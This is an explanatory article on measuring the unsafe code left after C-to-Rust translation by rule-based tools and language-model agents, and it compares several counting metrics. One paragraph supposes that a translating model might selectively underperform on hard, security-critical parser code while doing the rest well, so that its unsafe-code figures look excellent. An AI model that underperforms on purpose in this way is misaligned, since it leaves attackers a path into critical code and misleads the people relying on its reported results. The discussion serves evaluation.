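# Measuring residual unsafe code in AI-driven C-to-Rust migration

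## What a C-to-Rust migration is meant to remove

A C-to-Rust migration replaces a C program with an equivalent one in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in C. C dates from 1972, and operating systems, network software and cryptographic libraries still depend on it. C programmers manage memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker read secrets or take over the machine. *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, an article in Communications of the ACM, attributes about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Microsoft's codebase to memory bugs. Rewriting old C by hand takes a lot of skilled labour, so researchers and companies have turned to automatic translators and, more recently, to large language models. The researchers and companies usually judge the result by how much "unsafe" code, a technical term in Rust, remains.

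### Two memory errors and how Rust stops them

The following C fragment copies `n` bytes of input, possibly from the network, into an eight-byte buffer. It contains two errors.

```c
char *buf = malloc(8);
for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
    buf[i] = input[i];      /* writes past the end if n > 8 */
free(buf);
putchar(buf[0]);            /* reads memory already freed */
```

The loop can cause a buffer overflow. C does not check `i` against the size of the buffer, so an input longer than the buffer overwrites the memory after it, and whoever supplies the input chooses the bytes. The last line is a use-after-free. After `free`, the system may reuse that memory for something else, but `buf` still holds the old address. A C compiler may warn about code this simple, but it does not have to reject it.

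Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was similar to a buffer overflow, except that the program read past the end of the buffer instead of writing past it. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry estimate that it affected at least half a million servers and cost at least $500 million to clean up.

The same fragment in safe Rust looks much the same:

```rust
let mut buf = vec![0u8; 8];
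for i in 0..n {
    buf[i] = input[i];      // stops the program at i = 8
}
drop(buf);
println!("{}", buf[0]);     // compile error: buf has moved
```

This version does not compile because of the last line. Every value in Rust has one owner, and `drop(buf)` transfers ownership of the buffer to a function that frees it, so the compiler rejects any later use of `buf`. Without the last line, the program compiles, and a run-time bounds check catches the overflow. Each indexing operation compares `i` with the length of the buffer, and at `i = 8` the program halts before it writes past the end.

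Most functions only need temporary access to data, so they borrow it through a reference, which does not let them free the memory. The compiler checks that each borrow ends before the owner frees the data, and it forbids a reference that can modify a value while any other reference to that value is in use.

Applying these rules requires information that C source code leaves implicit. A C pointer does not record which code should free the memory it points to or how long the address stays valid. A translator has to infer both from the program's behaviour, which is most of what makes good translation hard.

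Even a perfect migration would not rule out every kind of bug, because safe Rust still permits some. The Rust Project's *What Unsafe Rust Can Do* lists deadlocks, memory leaks and integer overflow among them.

### What an unsafe context permits

The compiler errs on the side of caution and rejects some correct programs. Other programs have to talk to hardware or to the operating system in ways that no compiler can check. For both cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`, with which a programmer marks a block or a whole function and takes over responsibility for its memory safety. The language reference, in the Rust Project's *Unsafety*, lists eight unsafe operations, which safe code may not perform:

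- dereferencing a raw pointer, that is, reading or writing memory through it;
- reading or writing a mutable global variable, or an unsafe one that belongs to external code;
- accessing a field of a union (a type whose fields share the same memory), other than to assign to it;
- calling an unsafe function;
- calling a function that relies on special processor features from one that does not enable them;
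- implementing an unsafe trait, an interface that comes with a promise the compiler cannot verify;
- declaring an `extern` block, which names functions or variables from outside Rust;
- applying an unsafe attribute, such as the one that fixes the name under which other languages find a function.

A raw pointer is a C-style address. It may be null, it may point to freed memory, and several raw pointers may modify the same location. Creating one is safe, but dereferencing it requires an unsafe context.

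Rust's other rules still apply inside an unsafe block. The Rust Project's *Unsafe Rust* explains that the borrow checker stays on, and that references inside the block get the same checks as references outside it. An unsafe block marks a place where the compiler cannot rule out a fault, even if there is none, which is why good practice keeps such blocks small.

These operations are dangerous because they can cause undefined behaviour, for which the language sets no requirements. The compiler optimises on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs. If it does, the program may crash, silently corrupt its data or appear to work. In both C and Rust, following a pointer to freed memory is undefined behaviour. So is a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. Both are still undefined behaviour inside an unsafe block, but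 there the programmer, rather than the compiler, is responsible for avoiding them.

Programmers often put unsafe operations inside a function that safe code may call. For example, the standard library's `split_at_mut` divides an array at a given position and returns a modifiable reference to each part. The obvious version in safe Rust does not compile because the borrow checker cannot verify that the two references never overlap. An implementation with raw pointers works if it first checks that the position lies within the array. With that check, no safe caller can make the function misuse memory. The Rust Project's *Behavior considered undefined* calls unsafe code sound if safe code cannot misuse it to produce undefined behaviour, and unsound otherwise. The compiler does not verify soundness. Deleting the check from `split_at_mut` would make the function unsound, but its signature would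 stay the same and every caller would still compile.

Rust code also has to work with C code, which it does through the foreign-function interface (FFI) that lets each language call the other. Rust code can declare a C function and call it, normally in an unsafe context because the Rust compiler cannot check the C code. Rust code can also export a function under a C name and calling convention so that C programs can call it. A team can then replace a C library with a Rust one without changing the programs that use it, or migrate a large program piece by piece.

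C callers pass raw pointers, so the Rust side needs wrapper functions that convert between C and Rust types and should pass the work to an inner function. The interface also does not stop errors from spreading. Rust Project documentation warns that if a C function called from Rust triggers undefined behaviour, the whole program has undefined behaviour, and the effects can reach the Rust code.

### Three routes from C to Rust

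The oldest of the three routes is rule-based. C2Rust, the best-known tool of this kind, parses the C source and rewrites each construct as its nearest Rust equivalent. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, show what that means with three versions of the program that prints "Hello World". The statement that does the printing reads as follows in the original C, in the Rust that a skilled developer would write, and in the output of C2Rust:

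```
C:        printf("Hello World\n");
Rust:     println!("Hello World");
C2Rust:   printf(b"Hello World\n\0" as *const u8 as *const libc::c_char);
```

The hand-written Rust program takes three lines and C2Rust's takes eleven. The extra lines declare C's `printf` as an external function, wrap the call to it in an unsafe function, `main_0`, and call `main_0` from an unsafe block in the real `main`. The string keeps the zero byte that C uses to mark its end. The file is valid Rust, but it does what the C program did, using the same C library and a raw pointer. This is transliteration, a translation that keeps the structure and idioms of the source. Okhravi and colleagues observe that turning C into entirely unsafe Rust adds no safety. Transliteration can still be a useful first step, because the output usually behaves like the original, and rule-based tools such as Laertes and Crown then try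 to replace some of its raw pointers with references.

The second route uses a language model to make the improvements. C2SaferRust divides C2Rust's output into units of under 150 lines and has a model rewrite each one. This approach inherits any errors in C2Rust's output. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst tried several tools on SPHINCS+, a digital signature program that builds in 128 configurations. Two of its C files declare the same function with conflicting return types. C2Rust copied both declarations, producing code that compiled but misbehaved. C2SaferRust worked from that code and also failed in all 128 configurations.

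The third route translates C directly to Rust. Earlier systems split the program into functions, had a model translate each one, and gave the model compiler errors and test failures to fix. Schesch and Ernst's system, ACTOR, instead gives an agent (a model that can edit files and run programs) the whole project and lets it choose its strategy. In a second step, the agent tests its translation against the original C.

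ACTOR passed 325 of the 338 cases in Okhravi and colleagues' benchmark. C2Rust passed 204, and the model GPT-5.4 passed 154 when it had to translate each project in a single reply. ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes entirely from the 128 cases that are configurations of SPHINCS+, all of which ACTOR passed and C2Rust failed. On the other 210, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR 197. The case for using a model therefore depends more on getting code that a Rust programmer would recognise as Rust than on getting a program that works. The drawback is that the agent, rather than a fixed set of rules, decides file by file which parts of the C to redesign and which to copy.

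### Who wants these migrations

The largest public research effort is TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust"), a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The aim, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer and so eliminate the whole class of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in C programs. The C2Rust version of "Hello World" does not meet that standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Okhravi and colleagues work, evaluates the competing teams for correctness, safety, idiomatic style and speed. In its report, the laboratory describes full automation as an aspiration and expects human judgement to remain necessary.

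In the "Great Refactor", Bradley and Sastry propose a time-limited non-profit that would use AI to move 100 million lines of critical open-source code to Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with parsers, network protocols and system utilities, because the worst vulnerabilities have tended to be in that code. They would also track adoption and effects on security, but the headline target is the number of lines moved.

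US agencies have mostly offered encouragement. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director urged developers towards memory-safe languages in 2024, and the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued joint guidance in 2025. Companies have moved further in the past year:

- Google used AI to help rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust, as Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the new version kept the old one's speed, and the project showed that AI translations still need human oversight.
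- Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is funding a three-year project at the University of Bristol on translating codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines. Linuxiac's *Canonical Backs New Project to Translate Large C Codebases Into Safe Rust* names AppArmor and snap-confine as the test cases, both of which restrict what other programs on a machine can do. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, shares the cost, and the team will treat AI output as untrusted until it has shown that the Rust behaves like the C, ETN's *Tekoäly muuntaa Ubuntun koodin Rustiksi* reports.
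- At Microsoft, the engineer Galen Hunt set himself the goal in December 2025 of replacing the company's C and C++ by 2030, according to CNews' *Создатель Linux Ubuntu подарит миру переводчик с самого главного языка программирования* (2026). This was his own goal and not a commitment by the company.

### A migration that is nearly complete

Much of the software in these plans is critical code, meaning code that handles untrusted input or that a security property of the program depends on. Suppose a library has 100 functions of similar size, of which 95 format text, read settings and keep records, and five parse network packets. A translator turns the 95 into safe Rust but transliterates the five parsers, keeping their raw pointers. Its makers can truthfully report that 95 per cent of the functions are now safe. But an attacker who sends malformed packets still reaches the same logic, with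 the same missing bounds checks.

In that example, a count of residual unsafe code would at least include the five functions. Other remnants of the C are harder to see. The new program may still call the old C through FFI, or perform unsafe operations inside functions it declares safe. It may also reproduce the C design in memory-safe Rust, which poses no memory hazard but can preserve other faults of the original.

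Okhravi and colleagues found a small case of misplaced safety in a TRACTOR team's output. The output contained a safe inner function and an unsafe wrapper that duplicated all of the inner function's logic but never called it. A list of safe functions would have included the inner function, but callers of the library ran the unsafe copy.

A model might convert the easy code thoroughly but leave the critical code effectively unchanged because code full of pointer arithmetic is hard to translate and often handles untrusted input. The model could also be selectively underperforming, which means doing worse on some parts of a task than it is able to while doing the rest well. In either case the summary figure might look excellent, and it is an open question whether current measurements would show that the critical code was left effectively unchanged.

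## How unsafe code is counted

Researchers have not agreed on a unit for residual unsafe code. Some count unsafe blocks or the lines inside them, others count raw pointers or individual operations, and several divide the result by the size of the program. Different measures can rank the same two translations in opposite orders.

A small function is enough to show this. In C, it adds up an array by moving a pointer along until it reaches the end:

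```c
int sum(const int *p, size_t n) {
    int total = 0;
    const int *end = p + n;
    while (p != end)
        total += *p++;
    return total;
}
```

The literal version in Rust, close to what C2Rust would write, keeps the moving pointer and the C interface:

```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(mut p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    let end: *const i32 = p.offset(n as isize);
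    while p != end {
        total += *p;
        p = p.offset(1);
    }
    total
}
```

The first line and the words `extern "C"` let C programs call the function under its old name. `offset` moves a pointer by a number of elements. It is an unsafe function because the compiler cannot check that the new address still lies within the array.

The block version takes a slice, which is a reference to a run of elements that also carries its length. Its signature is safe, but the body still moves a raw pointer inside an unsafe block (`add` is a form of `offset` that only moves forward):

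```rust
pub fn sum(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    let mut p: *const i32 = v.as_ptr();
    unsafe {
        let end: *const i32 = p.add(v.len());
        while p != end {
            total += *p;
            p = p.add(1);
        }
    }
    total
}
```

The slice version has no raw pointers:

```rust
pub fn sum(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total: i32 = 0;
    for x in v {
        total += x;
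    }
    total
}
```

All three versions return the same total for a valid array, as long as the total fits in 32 bits. The block and slice versions assume that every caller is already written in Rust.

### Counting what sits inside unsafe code

The simplest measure is the number of unsafe blocks. *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim et al., 2026) uses it to compare Rust that a model wrote from C code with Rust that it wrote from a plain-language description of the same program. The count treats a block of one statement the same as a block of a thousand. It also ignores functions marked unsafe as a whole. The literal version of `sum` contains no unsafe block, so it scores the same as the slice version. C2Rust marks functions unsafe by default, so its translation of a large program could in principle contain a single unsafe block, as its translation of "Hello World" does.

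Counting lines deals with both problems. *C2SAFERRUST* (Nitin, Krishna et al., 2025) counts every line inside an unsafe block and treats the body of an unsafe function as one. It compares the counts for C2Rust's output before and after running the paper's tool, C2SaferRust, on it.

However, a line inside an unsafe block doesn't necessarily do anything unsafe. The body of the literal version has seven lines, but only three contain an operation that safe code can't perform. The block version performs equivalent operations on three lines, but only five of its lines count as unsafe because its block starts later and ends earlier. The count can also fall when a tool deletes code that never ran and so posed no risk. For example, C2Rust emits unreachable branches, such as one that begins `if 0 != 0`, and C2SaferRust removes them. Each line removed from an unsafe function lowers the count by one.

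Two more of Nitin and colleagues' measures describe what the unsafe code contains. One is the number of type casts inside unsafe blocks, which they include because a cast between pointer types bypasses Rust's type system. The cast is a safe operation, and the danger arises when the program uses the resulting pointer. A programmer can therefore lower the count by moving a cast to the line above the block, without changing what the program does. The count also includes harmless conversions, such as `n as isize` in the literal version, which turns one kind of integer into another.

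The other measure is the number of function calls inside unsafe blocks. Nitin and colleagues have in mind calls such as `std::alloc::alloc`, which reserves raw memory, but their definition as written covers any call in that position. It therefore counts three calls in the block version, including one to `v.len()`, an ordinary safe function, and two in the literal version. The block version is the worst of the three versions on this measure.

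A call count has a further weakness in a partial migration, because a call through FFI into a C library counts once, however much C code it runs. None of the measures here includes the C code that the Rust program still links to, although that code is part of the residual unsafe code.

These counts can change by different amounts even within one program. When Nitin and colleagues applied C2SaferRust to `pwd`, the Unix command that prints the current directory, casts inside unsafe code fell by 30 per cent and unsafe lines by 25 per cent, but calls fell only from 875 to 871.

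### Counting raw pointers

The remaining two of Nitin and colleagues' five measures come from earlier work on Laertes. They are based on raw pointers rather than the `unsafe` keyword.

A raw-pointer declaration is an appearance of the type `*const T` or `*mut T`, where `T` is the type of the data the pointer refers to. Nitin and colleagues define the measure to include function signatures and structure fields, but when they discuss their results, they say that it counts only variable bindings, where the program gives a pointer a name. A pointer passed to a function therefore counts only if the program first stores it in a variable. This explains why declarations in `pwd` rose from 38 to 40 among the functions that the test suite runs. Nitin and colleagues say the increase does not mean that the program became less safe.

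The quirk can also make a translation look safer than it is. Nitin and colleagues show C2SaferRust's version of `simple_cat`, a function in the `cat` command that copies a file to the output. Its parameter used to be a raw pointer and is now a slice, so there is one fewer raw pointer declaration. But the body converts the slice back into a raw pointer to pass it to `safe_read`, a C-style function that fills the buffer. A count of variable bindings doesn't include that raw pointer.

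Counting dereferences measures the danger more closely than counting declarations. Nitin and colleagues count each expression of the form `*e` where type checking shows that `e` is a raw pointer. Each version of `sum` that uses a raw pointer has one dereference.

Counting dereferences misses memory access inside a called function. The C function `memcpy` copies a given number of bytes from one address to another, and C2Rust translates it as a call to the same C function. Heartbleed leaked data through a `memcpy` call whose length the attacker chose. A literal Rust translation of that call would add one to the count of unsafe calls but nothing to the count of dereferences.

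In *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust*, Dehghan, Sun and colleagues (2025) add a count of pointer arithmetic, which they say no earlier work had measured. Their system, Rustine, rewrites the C before translation so that moving pointers become array indices, and they use the count to check whether that worked. It includes method calls on raw pointers that compute a new address, such as `add`. Pointer arithmetic is worth counting because a buffer overflow often starts with an address that has moved too far. But the count does not distinguish a step through a fixed table from a step through a network packet.

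### Text search, syntax trees and an instrumented compiler

Two tools can apply the same definition to the same program and still disagree, because they extract the count differently.

A text search is the easiest way to count unsafe code, but it cannot work for some measures. An asterisk in Rust may dereference a raw pointer, dereference an ordinary reference, multiply two numbers or form part of a pointer type. Telling these apart requires type information, which a text search lacks. The word `unsafe` is easier to find, but it also appears in comments and strings, which inflates the count. Macros cause undercounting. If a macro contains one unsafe block and the program uses the macro fifty times, a search finds one block, while the compiler processes fifty. Dehghan and colleagues report that some earlier pipelines used search patterns for raw pointers and unsafe constructs, and they call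 the results error-prone and incomplete.

Changes in the language also shift a text count. Rust introduces incompatible changes through editions, and each package chooses the edition it follows. The 2024 edition made the keyword `unsafe` compulsory in two places where older code did without it: on blocks that declare external functions, and on attributes such as `no_mangle`. It also makes the compiler warn when an unsafe function performs an unsafe operation outside an explicit unsafe block. In the 2024 edition, the literal version of `sum` would therefore begin like this:

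```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn sum(mut p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32 {
    unsafe {
```

The word `unsafe` now appears three times instead of once, and the number of unsafe blocks has gone from zero to one, though the function does the same thing as before. A search for the old spelling `#[no_mangle]` would find nothing, which would suggest that the function is no longer exported for C programs to call. Comparing two translators by text search is fair only if both outputs use the same Rust edition.

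A more reliable method is to count from the compiler's representation of the program. After parsing the source and expanding macros, the compiler has a tree in which each expression has a known kind and, after type checking, a known type. Rustine's counter searches this tree for dereferences of raw pointers and for raw-pointer types in variable bindings, function signatures and type annotations. The tree does not include comments, so the word `unsafe` in a comment is not counted.

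Working from the compiler does not guarantee a complete count. Dehghan and colleagues found several gaps in C2SaferRust's counter, which does not rely on text search either. It does not support Rust 1.81 or later. It cannot compute its measures inside methods, the functions that Rust attaches to a type. It also fails on complex statements, and Dehghan and colleagues give this example:

```rust
sum += unsafe { *w } * unsafe { *i.add(k as usize) }
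```

The counter would miss the statement's two unsafe blocks, two raw-pointer dereferences, unsafe call and cast. Skipping methods is probably the more serious gap. C has no methods, but a translator that redesigns a program for Rust will turn many of its functions into methods. The more thorough the redesign, the more unsafe code the counter will miss.

Dehghan and colleagues also object that C2SaferRust reports fewer unsafe issues because it marks whole functions as unsafe where blocks around particular statements would do. Marking a whole function does lower the count of unsafe regions, since one region replaces several small ones. It also raises the number of unsafe lines, as the literal version of `sum` shows. Dehghan and colleagues have a stake in the comparison, because Rustine competes with C2SaferRust and the recalculated figures come from their own pipeline. But both groups have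 published their code, so others can check the criticism.

The TRACTOR evaluators count operations that need an unsafe context, whatever code surrounds them. Okhravi and colleagues modified the Rust compiler to report each such operation, including inline assembly (machine instructions written directly into the source). Safe statements inside an unsafe block are not counted, and splitting the block in two or extending it over a whole function does not change the count. The literal and block versions of `sum` each score three, for two calls that move the pointer and one dereference.

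This is the most meaningful of the counts, but Okhravi and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The tool cannot determine whether an unsafe operation was necessary. Some of TRACTOR's test cases are libraries that must remain drop-in replacements for the C originals. Exposing their functions to C programs requires unsafe code, so even a perfect translation would not score zero. The tests that produce stand-alone programs have no such requirement, though some of their unsafe code may still be reasonable. The tool also cannot distinguish a wrapper that only converts types from one that contains the program's logic. The evaluators found the duplicated function in one team's output only by reading the code. Okhravi and colleagues therefore publish the raw numbers with a description of what the unsafe code does.

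### What to divide by

A large program will usually contain more unsafe code than a small one, so many researchers report the proportion of code that is unsafe. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that first translates C into Rust with the same interface, then refines the result into more natural Rust. The paper divides the number of tokens (names, numbers and symbols) inside unsafe blocks or unsafe functions by the total number of tokens in the program. Unlike a line count, a token count barely changes when the code is reformatted. *C2RustXW* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose system gives a model a structured summary of the C program along with the code, divides unsafe lines of Rust by total lines of Rust.

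Both proportions divide by the size of the output, so padding improves the score. A translation with 50 unsafe lines out of 100 scores 50 per cent. Adding 100 lines of safe but pointless code lowers the score to 25 per cent without removing any unsafe lines.

In an extreme case from Yan and colleagues' own results, the tool with the lower percentage of unsafe lines left more than sixty times as much unsafe code. They ran C2Rust and C2RustXW on 49 medium-sized programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming exercises, and both tools produced Rust that compiled for all 49. C2Rust's output had 375,147 lines, of which 30.96 per cent, or about 116,000, were unsafe. C2RustXW's had 4,962 lines, of which 37.00 per cent, or about 1,800, were unsafe.

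Dividing by the number of lines in the original C avoids this, because the translator cannot change that number. The 49 programs total 4,431 lines of C, which gives about 26 unsafe lines of Rust per line of C for C2Rust and about 0.4 for C2RustXW. The ranking reverses and now matches the amount of unsafe code that someone would have to review.

Some researchers already make this correction for a different measure. Tadesse and colleagues divide warnings from Clippy, Rust's standard style checker, by lines of C. Dehghan and colleagues take the number of warnings per thousand lines and multiply it by the ratio of Rust lines to C lines. If the thousand lines are lines of Rust, the Rust lines cancel and the two methods agree:

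```
(warnings / Rust lines) × (Rust lines / C lines) = warnings / C lines
```

The same arithmetic works for unsafe lines or unsafe operations, but it still requires an agreed way to count the C code. For example, Genann, a small neural-network library used in several of these evaluations, has 690 lines according to Dehghan and colleagues and 877 according to Yan and colleagues.

Another option is to compare the output with a C2Rust translation of the same program. Nitin and colleagues do this and report that unsafe code fell by up to 28 per cent. The comparison suits a tool that starts from C2Rust's output. However, any bloat in the baseline affects the result, so a tool gets credit for merely tidying up verbose code.

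The result also depends on which programs and functions the researchers include. Besides the share of unsafe tokens, Zhou and colleagues report the share of translated programs that contain no unsafe code. A program with one unsafe block fails this test, even if the tool reduced a thousand unsafe operations to one. The share excludes programs that the tool failed to translate. In their comparison, C2SaferRust successfully translated 90 of 100 programs from one dataset, and 41 of those 90 (45.6 per cent) contained no unsafe code. SACTOR's 100 per cent on the same dataset likewise covers only the 80 programs that it translated successfully.

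Such a score is of very little use when the failure rate is high. Yan and colleagues ran SACTOR on 200 CodeNet programs, using a different model from the one in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Only 25 of the translations compiled, and only two of those gave the right output, yet SACTOR's proportion of unsafe lines was 0.00 per cent. If programs with the most difficult pointer code tend to fail, the measure leaves out the programs where unsafe code would have been hardest to remove.

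The measured reduction in unsafe code can depend greatly on which functions are counted. In Nitin and colleagues' seven programs, C2SaferRust reduced unsafe lines by 24 per cent on average across all functions, but by 14 per cent across the functions that the tests run. One likely reason is that C2SaferRust keeps a rewritten piece of code only if the program still passes its tests, and a rewrite of a function that no test runs is very unlikely to fail them.

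### SAFE% and RUST%

Sartakov (2026), in *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, tracks a migration with two percentages that avoid counting the keyword altogether. He translated iodine, a program that carries internet traffic inside DNS queries, from about 12,500 lines of C. He started from C2Rust's output and had a model replace it function by function, like the planks of the ship of Theseus, while the program kept working. The percentages use four counts:

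- EX is the number of functions declared `unsafe extern "C"`, the form that C2Rust gives to every translated function.
- NM is the number of `#[no_mangle]` annotations, which keep a function's C name visible to other programs.
- PA is the number of uses of raw-pointer arithmetic.
- DU is the number of what Sartakov calls deep unsafe operations, such as `copy_nonoverlapping` and `write_bytes`, which copy or fill a stretch of memory through raw pointers.

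A subscript zero marks the value in the original C2Rust output:

```
SAFE% = 100 × (1 − (EX + NM) / (EX₀ + NM₀))
RUST% = 100 × (1 − (PA + DU) / (PA₀ + DU₀))
```

Each percentage is the share of the original items that the migration has removed. For iodine, the starting values were 178 EX, 73 NM, 319 PA and 144 DU. If the model had removed all the pointer arithmetic and none of the deep unsafe operations, RUST% would be 100 × (1 − 144/463), or 68.9. The reverse would give 31.1. The formula weights every item equally, so a call that copies a whole packet to an unchecked address counts as much as moving a pointer by one byte, and the more numerous kind of item affects RUST% more.

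Sartakov leaves out the raw count of `unsafe` because it would penalise good work. For example, an unsafe function might call C in three places but contain the keyword only once, in its signature. A careful rewrite makes the function safe to call and puts a narrow unsafe block around each of the three calls. This raises the count to three, even though the new version is easier to check and callers no longer have to ensure its safety.

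Sartakov's argument against the raw count is sound, but the replacement also has a weakness. SAFE% measures only functions' external interfaces, so a translator can drop `unsafe extern "C"` and `#[no_mangle]` from a function, wrap the entire old body in one unsafe block, and still get a full SAFE% score. RUST% is supposed to catch this, since the pointer arithmetic remains in the body. But neither of its terms, as he describes them, mentions a plain dereference of a raw pointer, so both metrics may miss a function that dereferences a dangling pointer without doing arithmetic on it.

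The two percentages need to appear together. Iodine finished with a SAFE% of 95 but a RUST% of 57, and someone who saw only the first figure could easily think that 95 per cent of the program was safe. Sartakov also reports that the number of unsafe blocks in iodine's client, one half of the program, had fallen from roughly 86 to 40 by the end.

### The measures side by side

The table shows every measure for the three versions of `sum`, which are written for a Rust edition before 2024. Unsafe lines are those between the braces of an unsafe block or function. The token count covers the whole unsafe function or block. SAFE% and RUST% use the literal version as their baseline.

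| Measure | Literal version | Block version | Slice version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences of the word `unsafe` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe blocks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe lines | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Casts in unsafe code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls in unsafe code | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of pointer arithmetic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Operations needing an unsafe context | 3 | 3 | 0 |
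| Share of tokens in unsafe code | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Unsafe lines / lines of Rust | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| Unsafe lines / lines of C | 100% | 71% | 0% |
| Free of unsafe code | no | no | yes |
| SAFE% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| RUST% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every measure gives the slice version its best possible score, but the measures disagree about the block version. It scores worse than the literal translation on unsafe blocks and calls, better on lines, casts and tokens, and the same on pointers and operations. SAFE% gives it the score of a finished migration, while RUST% gives it the score of one that has not begun.

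The block version improves on the literal one because a slice always comes with its correct length, so no safe caller can make the function read past the end of the array. The literal version relies on every caller to pass a valid pointer and the right `n`. But the operation count, which is the best of these measures in most respects, is the same for both.

It would be tempting to conclude that SAFE% gets this case right. But suppose the translator keeps the unsafe block and gives the function the old parameters without the word `unsafe`:

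```rust
pub fn sum(mut p: *const i32, n: usize) -> i32
```

The compiler accepts this, but the function is now unsound because safe code can pass it any address and any length. It still has one unsafe block, five unsafe lines and three unsafe operations, and its SAFE% is still 100. The number of calls in unsafe code improves from three to two, because `n` replaces `v.len()`. None of the measures would reveal the unsoundness, because they are based only on how the function is written, and soundness depends on what callers may pass to it.

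## How much unsafe code AI translators leave, and how much of it is necessary

Published results range from a quarter fewer unsafe lines to no unsafe code at all. Better models explain part of that range, and differences in the test programs and counting methods explain much of the rest. Some of the remaining unsafe code does things that safe Rust cannot do, and some is code the translator failed to convert or never tried to, but the counts do not separate the two.

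### Three sets of results

Nitin and colleagues released C2SaferRust in January 2025 and tested it on seven GNU command-line utilities, including `cat` and `pwd`. The tool tries up to five times to make each piece of C2Rust's output safer. If no attempt compiles and passes the tests, the unsafe original stays in the program.

In *AdaTrans*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took on a smaller task, translating C solutions to 104 problems from LeetCode, a programming contest site. Each solution is a single file that reads text and prints an answer. Their system, AdaTrans, sorts every failure into a category, such as a syntax error, an ownership error or a wrong answer. The category determines the repair instructions and the amount of randomness in the model's next attempt.

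In *SpeC2Rust*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model write specifications for each module of a C program before it wrote any Rust. The model then generated the Rust mainly from the specifications and repaired it until it compiled and passed the program's tests. They tried this on eight command-line programs, including `cat` and `pwd`.

| | C2SaferRust | AdaTrans | SpeC2Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
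| Date | January 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Programs | 7 GNU utilities | 104 contest solutions | 8 command-line programs |
| Size of each | 5,859–14,423 lines of C2Rust output | one short file | 418–49,757 lines of C |
| Model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5.4 |
| Baselines | C2Rust | C2Rust, plain prompting, three model-based tools | C2Rust, three model-based tools |
| Tests | reach 13–35% of functions | 10–200 generated inputs per program | 2–45 test cases per program |
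| Programs that pass | 7 of 7 | 81% on average | 8 of 8 |
| Raw-pointer declarations | down 25% on average | no figure | 0 |
| Raw-pointer dereferences | down 22% on average | no figure | 0 |
| Unsafe lines | down 24% on average, 28% at best | under 0.1% of all lines | 0 |
| Programs with any unsafe code | 7 of 7 | 1.19% of those that pass | 0 of 8 |
| Unsafe share of C2Rust's lines | 72–82% | 97.94% | 51–92% |

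C2Rust, in the last row, follows fixed rules, but the unsafe share of its output still ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the program. The figures in the other rows may also depend on which programs were translated.

### Why the results are not comparable

AdaTrans's 1.19 per cent is one program in each of three runs. In Liu and colleagues' control experiment, the same model translated the files from a single plain prompt, and the rate was 1.05 per cent. That result doesn't support their view that the low rate comes from their repair instructions, which steer the model towards safe ways of handling memory. Contest solutions evidently rarely call for unsafe code. The repair loop did improve correctness, since the plain prompt solved only 25 per cent of the problems.

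The three evaluations also treat failures differently. When C2SaferRust cannot convert a piece of code, the unsafe original counts against the tool. The AdaTrans evaluation excludes every program the tool fails on, which was about a fifth of them. SpeC2Rust had no failed programs. A tool that fails on difficult code would therefore look worse under C2SaferRust's method than under AdaTrans's.

The tests also differ in strength. The tests for C2SaferRust's seven programs run only 314 of 1,210 functions. Yao and colleagues give the number of test cases per program, which is two for `pwd` and four for `cat`, but the share of functions tested can't be calculated from these counts.

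Yao and colleagues also ran C2Rust and C2SaferRust on `cat` and `pwd`, so their results can be compared more directly with those of Nitin and colleagues. For C2Rust's version of `cat`, Yao and colleagues count 311 raw-pointer dereferences, close to the 317 that Nitin and colleagues found. But they count 1,079 raw-pointer declarations where Nitin and colleagues count 192, probably because one count includes function signatures and the other covers only variables.

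The counts of unsafe lines also differ, apparently because Yao and colleagues mistakenly reported total lines as unsafe lines. They list 7,460 unsafe lines in C2Rust's `cat` and 5,859 in its `pwd`. Nitin and colleagues give these numbers as the programs' total lines, of which 5,625 and 4,201 are unsafe. The percentages in Yao and colleagues' paper, 75.40 and 71.70, match these smaller counts divided by the totals. The mistake doesn't affect SpeC2Rust's count of zero, but it slightly exaggerates how much unsafe code the other tools removed.

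With those corrections, the two papers show how much the choice of model matters. C2SaferRust left 4,189 unsafe lines in `cat` with GPT-4o mini and 674 with GPT-5.4, but dereferences fell only from 240 to 185. In `pwd`, unsafe lines fell from 3,151 to 536 and dereferences from 225 to 147. The newer model seems to have mainly drawn narrower unsafe blocks and deleted surplus code, while removing relatively few of the dangerous operations. The roughly sixfold drop in unsafe lines in `cat` therefore overstates the gain in safety.

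### What a zero establishes

Having no unsafe code is a stronger result than having even a small percentage. If a program's own source contains no unsafe code, the compiler has checked all of it, and a memory error can come only from a library the program uses or from a fault in the compiler. Such a program also can't call C functions directly.

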